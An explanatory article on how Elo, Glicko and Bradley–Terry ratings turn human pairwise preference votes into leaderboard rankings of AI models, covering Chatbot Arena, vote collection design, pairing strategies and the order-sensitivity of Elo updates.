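# Elo and Glicko ratings for human preference judgements of AI outputs

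## How preferences between pairs become a rating

Elo, Glicko and the Bradley–Terry model turn the results of many two-sided contests into one number per contestant. Elo and Glicko come from chess. AI developers and the operators of public leaderboards now apply all three to human preferences. A person reads two outputs for the same prompt and votes for the better one or for a tie. A program uses thousands of these votes to compute a rating for each competitor, which can be an AI model, a particular version of a model, or a source of human-made work. The rating estimates how often people prefer that competitor's outputs to those of the others.

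Voting on pairs suits outputs that have no answer key. When LMSYS launched the best-known of these leaderboards, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), it argued that questions to assistants are often open-ended and that a program to grade the answers is very hard to write. LMSYS also wanted a ranking that could handle too many models to compare every pair, place a new model after relatively few votes, and put all the models in a single order. A plain tally of wins works badly when some pairs of models are never compared or are compared more often than others.

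### Why a tally of wins misleads

Suppose voters compare three imaginary chatbots, A, B and C, and never call a tie.

| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | A wins 60, B wins 40 |
| B against C | 200 | B wins 160, C wins 40 |
| A against C | 14 | A wins 12, C wins 2 |

A won 72 of its 114 votes (63%), B won 200 of 300 (67%), and C won 42 of 214 (20%). B has the highest win rate, even though A beat B 60 to 40 head to head and also did better against C, winning 86% of those votes to B's 80%. B's win rate is higher than A's because two thirds of B's votes were against C, the weakest chatbot, while 100 of A's 114 votes were against B.

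A chess tournament score reflects only how a player did against the particular opponents he met, as the physicist Arpad Elo wrote in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). A schedule in which everyone meets everyone else equally often would fix this, but AI leaderboards seldom have one. In the first week of Chatbot Arena, LMSYS paired models according to a guess at their ranking, then switched to drawing pairs uniformly at random, and added one model towards the end, so the models received uneven numbers of votes.

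### A hidden strength behind the votes

The way out is to assume that every competitor has a strength that nobody can observe directly, and that two strengths together fix how often each side wins. In the Bradley–Terry model the strengths are positive numbers. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Strengths of 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C reproduce the imaginary votes exactly. A gets 6/10 of the votes against B, or 60%, and B gets 4/5 against C, or 80%. A gets 6/7 against C, which is 12 votes out of 14. The order is now A, B, C, and B's many comparisons with C don't raise its rank.

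The fourteen votes between A and C are redundant. A's odds against B are 3 to 2 and B's odds against C are 4 to 1, which multiply to give A odds of 6 to 1 against C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) retraces a 1955 argument that derives the Bradley–Terry formula from this rule alone, by requiring odds to multiply this way for every trio of competitors. The rule lets a leaderboard rank two models that no voter has compared, but it is an assumption that real votes can violate. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a clear margin, no three strengths would reproduce those preferences.

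Ratings are these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying odds becomes adding points. Bradley and Terry recommended logarithms themselves in 1952, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes: they advised readers to judge differences between competitors on the logarithms of the strengths. The Elo scale makes 400 points equal to a tenfold ratio of strengths. If D is A's rating minus B's, then a/b = 10^(D/400), and dividing the top and bottom of the formula above by a gives the win probability:

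P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The formula D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) converts a win rate p into a rating gap D. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, which gives a gap of 70 points, and B wins 80% of its comparisons with C, which gives a gap of 241. A wins 12 of its 14 comparisons with C, which gives a gap of 311, the sum of the other two gaps. If the three ratings average 1000, A is rated 1127, B 1057 and C 816.

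The 400 in the formula above comes partly from a numerical coincidence. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average. He modelled this variation with a normal curve whose standard deviation was 200 points, which gives a player who is 200 points stronger odds of 3.17 to 1. The formula above, the logistic curve, was his alternative. The square root of 10 is 3.16, close enough to 3.17 to make the two curves directly comparable, so he had the odds grow by that factor every 200 points and therefore tenfold every 400. The curves are still close at a 400-point difference, where the normal curve gives the stronger player a 92% chance of winning and the logistic curve gives 91%. Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the choice between them usually makes very little difference to the fitted model.

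### What a gap in points means

| Rating gap | Odds for the higher-rated side | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

For a 200-point gap, D/400 is 0.5, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and the higher-rated competitor's win probability is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Each additional point adds less probability than the one before. The first 200 points raise the win probability from 50% to 76%, and the next 200 raise it only to 91%. No finite gap gives 100%, so a competitor that has won every vote has no finite rating under the formula alone. Elo therefore called the performance rating for a perfect score indeterminate.

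Leaderboard gaps are often modest when converted to expected win rates. LMSYS's December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), listed sixteen models, from GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 to PPLX-7B-Online at 1016. At that 201-point gap, the last model's expected share of votes against the first is about one in four. Places three to seven, from Claude-2.1 at 1118 to Yi-34B-Chat at 1102, lay within 16 points. Claude-2.1's expected share against Yi-34B-Chat is 52 votes in 100, a lead few users would notice.

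Elo counted a draw as half a win, and LMSYS treated a tied vote as half a win and half a loss. With ties counted this way, the formula gives an expected score rather than a probability of winning. A rating gap of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, which could come from 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 votes, or from 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses.

To check whether real votes follow the curve, LMSYS compared the win rates implied by its first ratings with the actual win rates and judged that the ratings predicted them "relatively well". This was a weak test because the same votes had produced the ratings and the actual win rates left out ties.

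### Only differences count

Adding 100 to all three imaginary ratings puts A, B and C at 1227, 1157 and 916. Every difference D stays the same, and so does every win probability, so votes cannot show which of the two lists is right. In terms of strengths, the addition multiplies 6, 4 and 1 by 1.78, which cancels in a/(a + b). The overall level of the ratings is therefore a convention. Elo took 2000 as a reference point from older chess practice and kept it because players accepted it, but he wrote that other numbers would have worked as well.

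A rating has meaning only relative to the competitors and voters that produced it. On the first Arena leaderboard, in May 2023, vicuna-13b ranked first of nine open-source models with a rating of 1169, which it earned against eight other models of that spring, including one rated 858. On the December leaderboard, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 had 1112, and Vicuna-33B, a larger model of the same family, had 1093. These lower ratings do not show that either model was weaker than vicuna-13b, because they were earned against different competitors.

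A rating also does not measure absolute quality. If the developers of A, B and C all improved their chatbots but voters kept splitting 60 to 40, 80 to 20 and 6 to 1, the ratings would not change. The same splits would also produce the same ratings if all three chatbots answered badly and voters were picking the less bad answer each time.

### From chess tournaments to chatbots

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out the hidden-strength model in a 1928 paper and applied it to the New York chess tournament of 1924. The statistician Mark Glickman considers the paper far ahead of its time, and writes in *Introductory note to 1928* that the field then saw little work for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

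In 1959 the president of the United States Chess Federation appointed a committee, chaired by Elo, to review the federation's rating system. Elo found that none of the systems then in use was based on measurement theory, and he built one that was. The federation began rating its members with it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970.

Elo's system treats all ratings as equally precise, whether a player has played five games or five hundred. Glickman (2000) calls this its fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, and he devised Glicko in 1995 to fix it. Elo keeps one number per competitor and adjusts two ratings after each vote. Glicko also keeps an uncertainty for each rating, called the rating deviation, and uses it to set the size of the adjustments. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that strengths are fixed and fits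 them to all the votes at once, so the order of the votes makes no difference.

AI developers used the Elo scale before any public leaderboard did. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked paid crowdworkers to chat with two models at once and pick the better response at each turn. They fitted Elo scores to the win rates between pairs of models. They also had a preference model, a network that learns to predict such choices and gives each response a score. Its scores differ from Elo scores only in their units, so they converted them to Elo points by multiplying by about 174, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10.

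Anyone with a browser could vote in Chatbot Arena. Visitors typed their own prompts, got answers from two anonymous models and learned the models' names only after voting. The first leaderboard used 4,700 votes. A week later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) used 13,000 votes to rank 13 models. The new models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1.

Many public "Elo" scores are now Bradley–Terry fits on Elo's 400-point scale. By December 2023 LMSYS had replaced the vote-by-vote update with a Bradley–Terry fit, but its leaderboard column was still headed "Arena Elo Rating". *Chatbot Arena*, a later set of slides by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, made when the project had more than 1.5 million votes, describes the results as Bradley–Terry coefficients. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that operate a computer. Its published rating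 is a Bradley–Terry fit, with a running Elo value shown beside it because that is the number voters see move when they vote. The win probabilities in the table above also apply to these Bradley–Terry scores.

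## Collecting comparisons and turning rankings into matches

Before computing ratings, whoever runs the comparisons has to choose the judges, the pairs they will compare, what they will see and which answers they may give. The rating formula cannot correct for bad choices here. For example, if judges knew which company had made each output, the ratings would partly measure the companies' reputations.

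### What the judges see

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but chatbots sometimes mention their own name or developer. LMSYS used keywords to filter out such conversations. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) ranked ten tools that build websites and web apps from a written brief. They removed anything from the sites' addresses that could identify the tool.

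Both outputs should also answer the same request. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 chatbots. Each participant talked to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and every message went to both, so neither model could get easier questions. UI-Bench gave nine tools the full briefs but gave Figma Make shortened ones, because that tool accepts at most 500 characters. Figma Make finished second, and the votes can't show whether the shorter briefs helped or hurt it.

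An output's position on the screen can also affect the verdict. If two competitors are equally good but judges pick the left-hand output 55% of the time, a competitor that always appears on the left will get a lead of 35 points. Assigning the sides at random for every vote removes this lead on average. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and presented each model equally often as the first response and as the second. They also repeated 10% of the pairs with the order reversed, and on average more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same.

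Shuffling the order of outputs doesn't remove a bias toward a property of the outputs themselves, such as length. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people compared pairs of spoken replies from AI models. They picked the upper reply 49% of the time, which is consistent with chance, but picked the longer one 56.5% of the time. The longer replies may have been better, or people may have liked length for its own sake.

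### Which answers the judges may give

Jung and colleagues asked designers, web developers and other professionals a single question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They worried that asking which site people liked more would measure personal taste. They also didn't allow ties. A forced choice gives every vote a winner, but a judge who sees no difference has to guess, and that guess is recorded as a preference.

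Chatbot Arena lets voters choose either model, a tie or "both are bad". Many rating programs treat the last two alike. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a ranking of coding agents by the browser games they build, counts either answer as half a win for each side and discards skipped comparisons. But a "both are bad" vote depends on absolute quality, and people's standards for that can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

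This drift can change ratings even if nobody's preferences change. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In a hypothetical pair with no ordinary ties, where the stronger model always wins 70% of the votes with a winner and each "both are bad" vote counts as half a win, the same rise would shrink its lead from 122 points to 110.

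A tie doesn't always mean that two models are equally good. In the three datasets behind *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), 30–40% of votes were draws, and draws were more common on very easy prompts and on highly objective ones. Two models of very different strength can both name the capital of France, for example. The share of ties also depends on what judges are asked. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner and 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Prolific's own account of the project, *HUMAINE*, suggests that the safety question may not have applied to many conversations. Storing the prompt and the exact button each judge pressed lets an analyst later try more than one way of counting ties.

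### Who the judges are

UI-Bench used 194 invited professionals, and Jung and colleagues point out that their taste matches that of ordinary users only moderately. LMSYS expected its open crowd to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. HUMAINE recruited 23,404 paid participants through Prolific, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation in the US and the UK. This stratified sample has enough people in each group to weight the results to census figures and to check whether groups disagree. They did, most of all by age. The sample still covers only people in two countries who sign up for paid studies.

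Experts sometimes disagree with each other, so a crowd shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. LMSYS had graduate students, serving as experts, relabel a sample of Arena votes after checking the facts. The crowd agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Watts and colleagues collected three judgements for every pair of outputs and took the majority, recording a tie if all three differed.

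To limit careless votes, Du and colleagues kept judges on each page for at least the length of the audio, asked them to explain their choice, and discarded votes with irrelevant or copied explanations. They kept 1,602 of 1,912 comparisons. An operator should set such rules before seeing the ratings, because a filter chosen afterwards can favour a particular competitor.

### Why every competitor needs a link to the others

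Suppose W beats X in 60 of 100 votes, and Y beats Z in 80 of 100, but nobody compares W or X with Y or Z. The first result puts W 70 points above X, and the second puts Y 241 points above Z. If each pair averages 1000, the ratings are:

| Competitor | Each pair averages 1000 | After adding 500 to W and X |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1035 | 1535 |
| X | 965 | 1465 |
| Y | 1120 | 1120 |
| Z | 880 | 880 |

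Y is first in one column and third in the other. Both columns fit all 200 votes equally well, because the gap between W and X is the same in both columns, and so is the gap between Y and Z. The votes hold no information about how the two groups compare. An Elo program that starts all four competitors at 1000 will still produce a single sorted list, with no warning.

If we add 50 votes between X and Y, and X wins 30 of them, X is 70 points above Y, which puts W 140 points above Y and 381 above Z. All four are then on one scale, but every comparison between the two groups depends on those 50 votes. If X had won only 25, W and X would both be 70 points lower relative to Y and Z.

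A link also needs wins in both directions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, cites a 1957 result by Ford that each group must have at least one win over the other, however one divides the competitors into two groups. If X had won all 50 votes against Y, the gap between the two groups' ratings would have no finite best value, just as a competitor that wins every vote has no finite rating.

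Comparisons can become less useful for linking models as a leaderboard ages. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the example of Tom, who beats Susan at chess, and Susan, who beats Ronald at chess and tennis. These results suggest how Tom would do against Ronald at chess, but not at tennis. Similarly, a retired model's old Arena votes don't show how it would do on the different kinds of prompts that users have since moved on to. The paper simulated 2,000 votes among four models while the prompts shifted from one type of task to another, and retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Splitting the votes into subgroups also leaves fewer comparisons to link the models. To rank models separately for each group of voters, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) had to cut a later HUMAINE dataset from 33 models to 15 so that the comparisons stayed sufficiently connected.

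The number of votes per competitor is a poor measure of how well the votes link the competitors. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, use algebraic connectivity, which is calculated from the vote counts of all pairs and is zero when the competitors fall into unconnected groups. With three competitors and 300 votes, it is 150 if two of the pairs get 150 votes each, and 300 if all three pairs get 100 each. They prove an upper limit on the error of a Bradley–Terry fit that shrinks with the square root of the algebraic connectivity.

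Yang and Ma tested the idea on real Arena votes for 30 models. They compared two designs, each using 1,650 votes, with every model appearing in the same number of votes. The first design mostly repeated pairs within groups of three, while the second linked models across the whole field. The connectivity was about 8 in the first design and 95 in the second, and the second design's ratings came closer to reference ratings from votes that had been set aside.

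### Random, balanced and adaptive pairing

Random pairing makes every pair equally likely to be chosen for each vote. It quickly connects all the competitors through comparisons, and early results can't influence later pairings. However, many votes go to lopsided pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a vote gives about a rating gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the win probability. This is 0.25 for equal competitors and 0.083 at a gap of 400 points, so a vote between equals gives about three times as much information.

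A balanced design fixes in advance how many times each pair of models is compared. Watts and colleagues compared every pair on every prompt, so no model could gain from easier opponents or easier prompts. Their 20 Hindi models form 190 pairs, which gave 3,800 comparisons across 20 prompts. Repeats for the consistency check brought the total to 4,180. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, and Watts and colleagues concluded that the design would not be feasible for hundreds of prompts.

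Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to choose the next pair. How many judgements this saves depends on the goal. *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) tested 13 adaptive algorithms on human judgements of machine-written text, and the best one found the top system with about 80% fewer judgements than uniform pairing. On one Turkish–English translation dataset, the number fell from 19,479 to 2,028. These algorithms are designed only to find the top system, so they can leave the order of the others uncertain.

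LMSYS used adaptive pairing, favouring pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty of the win rate. If two pairs have equally variable results, this rule is about 30 times as likely to choose one with 10 votes as one with 100. In a simulation based on Arena data, adaptive pairing needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. To estimate the ratings themselves, adaptive pairing needed 16,400 votes and random pairing 17,200, a saving of only about 5%.

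MTalk-Bench always pairs the models with the closest current Elo ratings. Each vote is then most informative about the gap between the two models, but a small gap still takes many votes to establish. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes, and it takes about 4,800 votes between those two models for the excess over 50% to reach two standard errors. Du and colleagues had 1,602 votes in total across all competitors, and they found that extra comparisons did little to separate models that were nearly level. Pairing models with similar ratings may also leave few comparisons connecting the top and bottom of the list. Early ratings are noisy too, so a model with a few unlucky results may be matched with the wrong opponents for many votes.

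HUMAINE used TrueSkill, a rating system first built for multiplayer games, to choose the pairs whose outcomes were most uncertain. TrueSkill stores a mean and a standard deviation for each competitor. Each of the 22 groups had its own tournament, and the analysts then pooled all the votes.

UI-Bench also used TrueSkill, but considered more than close or uncertain ratings when choosing pairs. Before each vote, its program scored every pair of tools. A pair scored higher if it evened out how often the tools appeared, gave them new opponents, or had uncertain or similar ratings. It scored lower if the same expert had already seen it, if it had come up recently or too often, or if one of its tools was appearing too much. Each expert also saw all 30 briefs once before any brief was repeated. The 4,075 votes average about three for each pair of tools on each brief. That is little data for any single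 brief, so the headline rating averages over all 30.

Adaptive pairing leaves some pairs with far more votes than others. LMSYS and *3D GameDev Arena* correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing that pair. If one pair was four times as likely to be chosen as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. This matters when real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, because the fitted ratings then depend on which pairs were compared and how often. The correction requires some randomness in the choice of pairs and a record of the probabilities. UI-Bench's program always chose the highest-scoring pair, so it has no such probabilities to use.

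A Bradley–Terry fit can remain accurate even when pairs are chosen based on earlier results. Yang and Ma prove that their error limit still holds if an adversary sees the first results and then picks all the extra pairs, provided that the first round was well connected and the new votes follow the model. This supports starting with random or balanced pairs across the whole field and switching to adaptive pairing later.

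### When judges rank several outputs

A judge can also put several outputs in order at once. A ranking of k outputs contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so five outputs give ten. If the order is A, B, C, D, E, A beats four others, B beats three, C beats two and D beats one. The judge reads five outputs instead of the twenty, counting repeats, that ten separate comparisons would show.

The ten pairwise results from ranking five outputs are not independent. Once the judge has put A above B and B above C, A's win over C follows. Ten independent comparisons could come out in 1,024 ways, but five outputs have only 120 possible orders. The results also depend on the same few answers, so if A happens to produce an unusually good answer to this prompt, it gets four wins at once.

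If five equally strong competitors are ranked together, competitor A is equally likely to finish in any place, so it gets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 wins with equal probability. The variance of that count is 2, compared with 1 for four independent even votes. For k equal competitors, the ratio of these variances is (k + 1)/3. After 100 rankings of five, A has taken part in 400 pairs, but its win rate is only as precise as one from 200 independent votes. Its standard error is 3.5 percentage points, whereas a program that treats the pairs as independent will give 2.5.

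One remedy is to model the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. Each output's chance of being picked next is its strength divided by the total strength of those remaining. With the strengths of 6, 4 and 1 from the earlier chatbot example, the order A, B, C has probability 6/11 × 4/5, or 44%. Multiplying the three pairwise win probabilities instead gives 41%, and these products add up to only 86% across all six possible orders. The other 14% is the probability of circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which cannot occur in a ranking.

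TrueSkill can also use a whole ranking. It assumes that each competitor's performance varies around a mean, treats the ranking as the order of those performances, and updates all the ratings together.

An analyst can still keep the pairs and fit Bradley–Terry to them. If the rankings follow Plackett–Luce, each pair taken alone follows Bradley–Terry, so the fit estimates the right ratings and only the confidence intervals are wrong. Analysts usually correct the intervals by resampling whole rankings, which keeps all ten pairs from a ranking together.

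A more wasteful method uses each output in at most one pair. Yang and Ma do something similar with test answers. They pair each person's answers at random and use none of them twice, which makes the retained comparisons independent. For a ranking of five outputs, this method keeps only two of the ten pairs.

Ordinary two-way votes can also depend on each other. UI-Bench asked each expert for 60 votes and allowed up to 90, so one person's dislike of a certain layout could affect dozens of results. Resampling by expert, keeping each expert's votes together, accounts for this in the same way.

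## Computing Elo ratings one vote at a time

To process a vote, Elo needs only its result and the current ratings of the two competitors. A program then changes both ratings with the same formula:

R′ = R + K(S − E)

R is a competitor's rating before the vote, and R′ is its rating afterwards. S is its score in the vote: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. E is its expected score, calculated from the two current ratings with the win-probability formula. K is the K-factor, a constant the operator chooses. One vote can move a rating by at most K points.

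The opponent's actual and expected scores are 1 − S and 1 − E, so the opponent loses exactly as many points as the competitor gains. With K = 32 and equal ratings, the winner takes 16 points. A competitor with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76, so it gains 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a loss. It also loses 8 points for a tie, because a tie scores 0.5, which is below its expected score.

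### The same four votes in two orders

Suppose three models, F, G and H, all start at 1000, and K is 32. Four votes arrive in this order:

| Vote | Winner's expected score | Points moved | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F beats G | 0.500 | 16.0 | 1016.0 | 984.0 | 1000.0 |
| F beats H | 0.523 | 15.3 | 1031.3 | 984.0 | 984.7 |
| G beats H | 0.499 | 16.0 | 1031.3 | 1000.0 | 968.7 |
| G beats F | 0.455 | 17.4 | 1013.8 | 1017.5 | 968.7 |

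G finishes first. Now the program takes the same votes from last to first:

| Vote | Winner's expected score | Points moved | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G beats F | 0.500 | 16.0 | 984.0 | 1016.0 | 1000.0 |
| G beats H | 0.523 | 15.3 | 984.0 | 1031.3 | 984.7 |
| F beats H | 0.499 | 16.0 | 1000.0 | 1031.3 | 968.7 |
| F beats G | 0.455 | 17.4 | 1017.5 | 1013.8 | 968.7 |

This time F finishes first. F and G have identical records, since each beat the other once and beat H once. The model that wins the last vote finishes 3.6 points ahead because its opponent has the higher rating by then, and beating a higher-rated opponent adds more points.

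A smaller K reduces this effect. With K = 4, a win between equally rated models moves the winner by 2 points instead of 16, and after all four votes the last winner leads by only 0.06 points. But H, which lost both its votes, ends at 996 instead of 969, so the ratings also reflect less of the information in the votes.

With enough votes, the order in which they are counted can change the ratings even at K = 4, the default in Chatbot Arena's public code. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial based on that code, shows that when the operators processed their real votes in reverse order, GPT-4o replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro in first place. The other ratings also changed considerably.

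### Why a constant K never settles

The update has a statistical meaning that explains this behaviour. The likelihood of a set of votes is the probability of those results under the ratings, so ratings that fit the votes better have a higher likelihood. For one vote, the logarithm of the likelihood is ln E if the competitor wins and ln(1 − E) if it loses. Raising the competitor's rating by one point changes this logarithm by about (S − E)/s, which is (1 − E)/s after a win and −E/s after a loss, where s is 400 / ln 10, or about 174.

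Elo therefore moves each rating in the direction that makes the latest vote more likely, by an amount proportional to the slope. Repeating such steps, one observation at a time, is called stochastic gradient ascent, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) identifies K as its learning rate, so an operator can choose K by testing how well the ratings predict held-out results. Szczecinski (2026) shows in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* that Elo matches stochastic gradient ascent exactly only with the logistic curve. With Elo's original normal curve, the match is approximate.

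At the ratings that fit all the votes best, the slopes of the individual votes cancel out, but the slope of any single vote is still not zero. Suppose two equally strong models are both correctly rated 1000. With K = 32, the next vote that isn't a tie will put them 32 points apart. Later votes tend to close the gap, but each one also adds a new error. With a constant K these errors never die out, but they would if K shrank towards zero at a suitable rate as votes accumulated.

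Older votes also lose influence. If a lucky win gives a model 16 extra points, its expected score against an equally strong opponent rises by about 0.023. With K = 32, it will gain about 0.7 fewer points from its next vote, on average, than it would have without the lucky win. That removes 4.6% of the extra points, and after 15 such votes half of them are gone.

Szczecinski gives approximate formulas for both effects. Once the ratings have stopped drifting in any direction, they keep varying around their average with a variance of about sK/2. The remaining effect of the starting rating shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 4s/K votes, and he suggests waiting two to three times that long. For common values of K, the formulas give:

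| K | Standard deviation of a rating that has settled | Votes until an old vote's effect halves | Votes needed to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 points | 482 | 1,390–2,080 |
| 4 | 19 points | 120 | 350–520 |
| 16 | 37 points | 30 | 90–130 |
| 32 | 53 points | 15 | 45–65 |

The vote counts are for one model, not the whole leaderboard. Szczecinski tested the formulas with 30 simulated players. For an average K of 20, the predicted variance was 1,740 and the simulated variance was 1,762. For K = 60, they were 5,220 and 5,807, so the formula is less accurate when K is large.

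Two ratings can both be wrong, so the gap between them is noisier than either one. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to call one player better only if the gap is at least √(Ks), which corresponds to about 84% confidence. That is 75 points for K = 32 and 26 points for K = 4. In LMSYS's December 2023 table of sixteen models, the five from Claude-2.1 down to Yi-34B-Chat lay within 16 points, so a single run of Elo with K = 4 couldn't have ranked them reliably.

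### Players who improve and models that don't

Giving old results less weight is useful in chess because players' strength changes. The rating of a junior who has improved for a year should depend mainly on recent games, and a constant K achieves this without storing the old ones. LMSYS notes that the US Chess Federation gives experienced players a smaller K because their strength changes more slowly.

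A model with fixed weights doesn't improve between January and June. If the voters and prompts stay similar, a vote from January is as informative as one from June, and giving it less weight discards information. For evenly matched opponents, a settled rating with K = 4 is only about as precise as one based on 350 equally weighted votes, even if the model has received 12,000. With K = 32, it is about as precise as one based on 43.

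Some competitors do change, however. LMSYS warns that companies can alter a hosted model without notice, so it tries to pin each rating to a specific version. Arena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, says it is both a benefit and a drawback that its online score "never converges". It used the online method for RedTeam Arena, which rates human players, models, and the phrases that players try to make the models say.

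A constant K also guarantees that, in the long run, the win rate Elo predicts for each model, averaged over all its votes, matches the model's actual win rate. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proves this, and it holds even if the models or the voters change. It follows because a model's total rating change is K times the sum of its prediction errors. For example, if a model has risen by 200 points over 5,000 votes with K = 4, its errors average 200/(4 × 5,000), or one percentage point. The guarantee doesn't make the final ratings shown on a leaderboard accurate, because it covers only the average of thousands of predictions, each made with the ratings at that moment.

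### What *Elo Uncovered* found

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed test of these problems for language models in *Elo Uncovered*. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models, A and B, with a fixed probability that A wins. They then shuffled the votes into as many as 10,000 orders and computed Elo ratings for each order, starting from 1400 each time. Since the results of the votes never changed, any difference between runs came from the order alone.

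When A won at least 60% of the votes, the ratings were stable. When A's win probability was close to 50%, the two ratings crossed repeatedly in a single run, and the final ranking could be wrong. Averaging over many vote orders removed most of this instability, though using more than about 100 orders helped little. At 55%, A's average rating was consistently above B's.

Boubdir and colleagues also tried K-factors of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64. When votes were processed in a single order, larger values made wrong rankings more common for closely matched models. When ratings were averaged over 100 orders, larger values helped, because the ratings reached the right distance from each other sooner and averaging removed much of the added noise.

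Their third test used three models and two sets of votes, A against B and B against C. The models' true order was always A, B, C. Each cell in the table below gives two gaps between the ratings they reported, first A's lead over B and then B's lead over C. A minus sign means Elo put those two models in the wrong order.

| A's win rate over B, B's over C | True gaps | K = 1, one order | K = 1, 100 orders | K = 16, one order | K = 16, 100 orders |
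|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75% | 191, 191 | 149, 120 | 118, 149 | 270, 213 | 178, 198 |
| 75%, 51% | 191, 7 | 165, −23 | 153, −19 | 130, 67 | 185, 8 |
| 51%, 75% | 7, 191 | −17, 148 | −20, 142 | −41, 202 | 7, 166 |
| 54%, 51% | 28, 7 | 36, 7 | 26, 6 | 21, −20 | 40, 18 |

Only K = 16 averaged over 100 orders ranked the models correctly in all four scenarios. With K = 1, averaging did not help in the two scenarios that combined a close pair with a lopsided one. In the second scenario, for example, B's losses to A pull its rating down. C faces only B, so its rating follows B's down with a delay. With K = 1, ratings change so slowly that in nearly every order the votes ran out before C's rating caught up, so the average was wrong too.

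Boubdir and colleagues conclude that transitivity "is not guaranteed" in Elo ratings. When A beats B and B beats C, Elo may fail to rank A above C or to put all three in the right order. This finding is about the Elo calculation and doesn't show that people's preferences are circular, because the simulated preferences were consistent by design and the test included no votes between A and C.

### The human votes

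For the 2023 version, Boubdir and colleagues used human judgements on 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of the votes, and its lead hardly depended on K or the order of the votes. Dolly-v2-7B beat Dolly-v2-12B in only 51%. Ratings for that pair were volatile with a single order but stable with 100 orders if K was fairly small.

For the 2024 version, Boubdir and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena. They selected ten pairs of models with at least 300 non-tied votes per pair and sampled 300 from each. The pattern was the same. Claude-1 beat Claude-2.1 in 59% of the votes and stayed ahead at every setting. GPT-4-0314 beat GPT-4-0613 in only 51%, and processing the votes in a single order could reverse their ranking.

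For this last pair, averaging Elo ratings over different vote orders can make the ranking agree with the tally, but that doesn't show that voters really prefer the higher-ranked model. A 51% share of 300 votes is 153 to 147, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in four.

The Arena votes also allow a check on transitivity, because some trios of models have votes for all three pairs. Voters' preferences were transitive in both trios checked here. GPT-4-1106-preview beat GPT-4-0613 in 67% of the votes, and GPT-4-0613 beat Claude-2.1 in 61%. If odds multiply as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, GPT-4-1106-preview should beat Claude-2.1 in 76%, and it did so in 75%. With GPT-4-0314 in place of GPT-4-1106-preview, the prediction is 62% and the result was 65%, a difference that chance can easily explain with 331 votes.

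### What averaging over orders repairs

Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 100 random orders of the votes. They also suggest a small K for closely matched models and a larger one when there is a clear winner. The advice about K is hard to follow on a leaderboard, which usually has both kinds of pairs, because nobody knows in advance which is which. Their own three-model test suggests using a K large enough for the ratings to settle and averaging out the noise.

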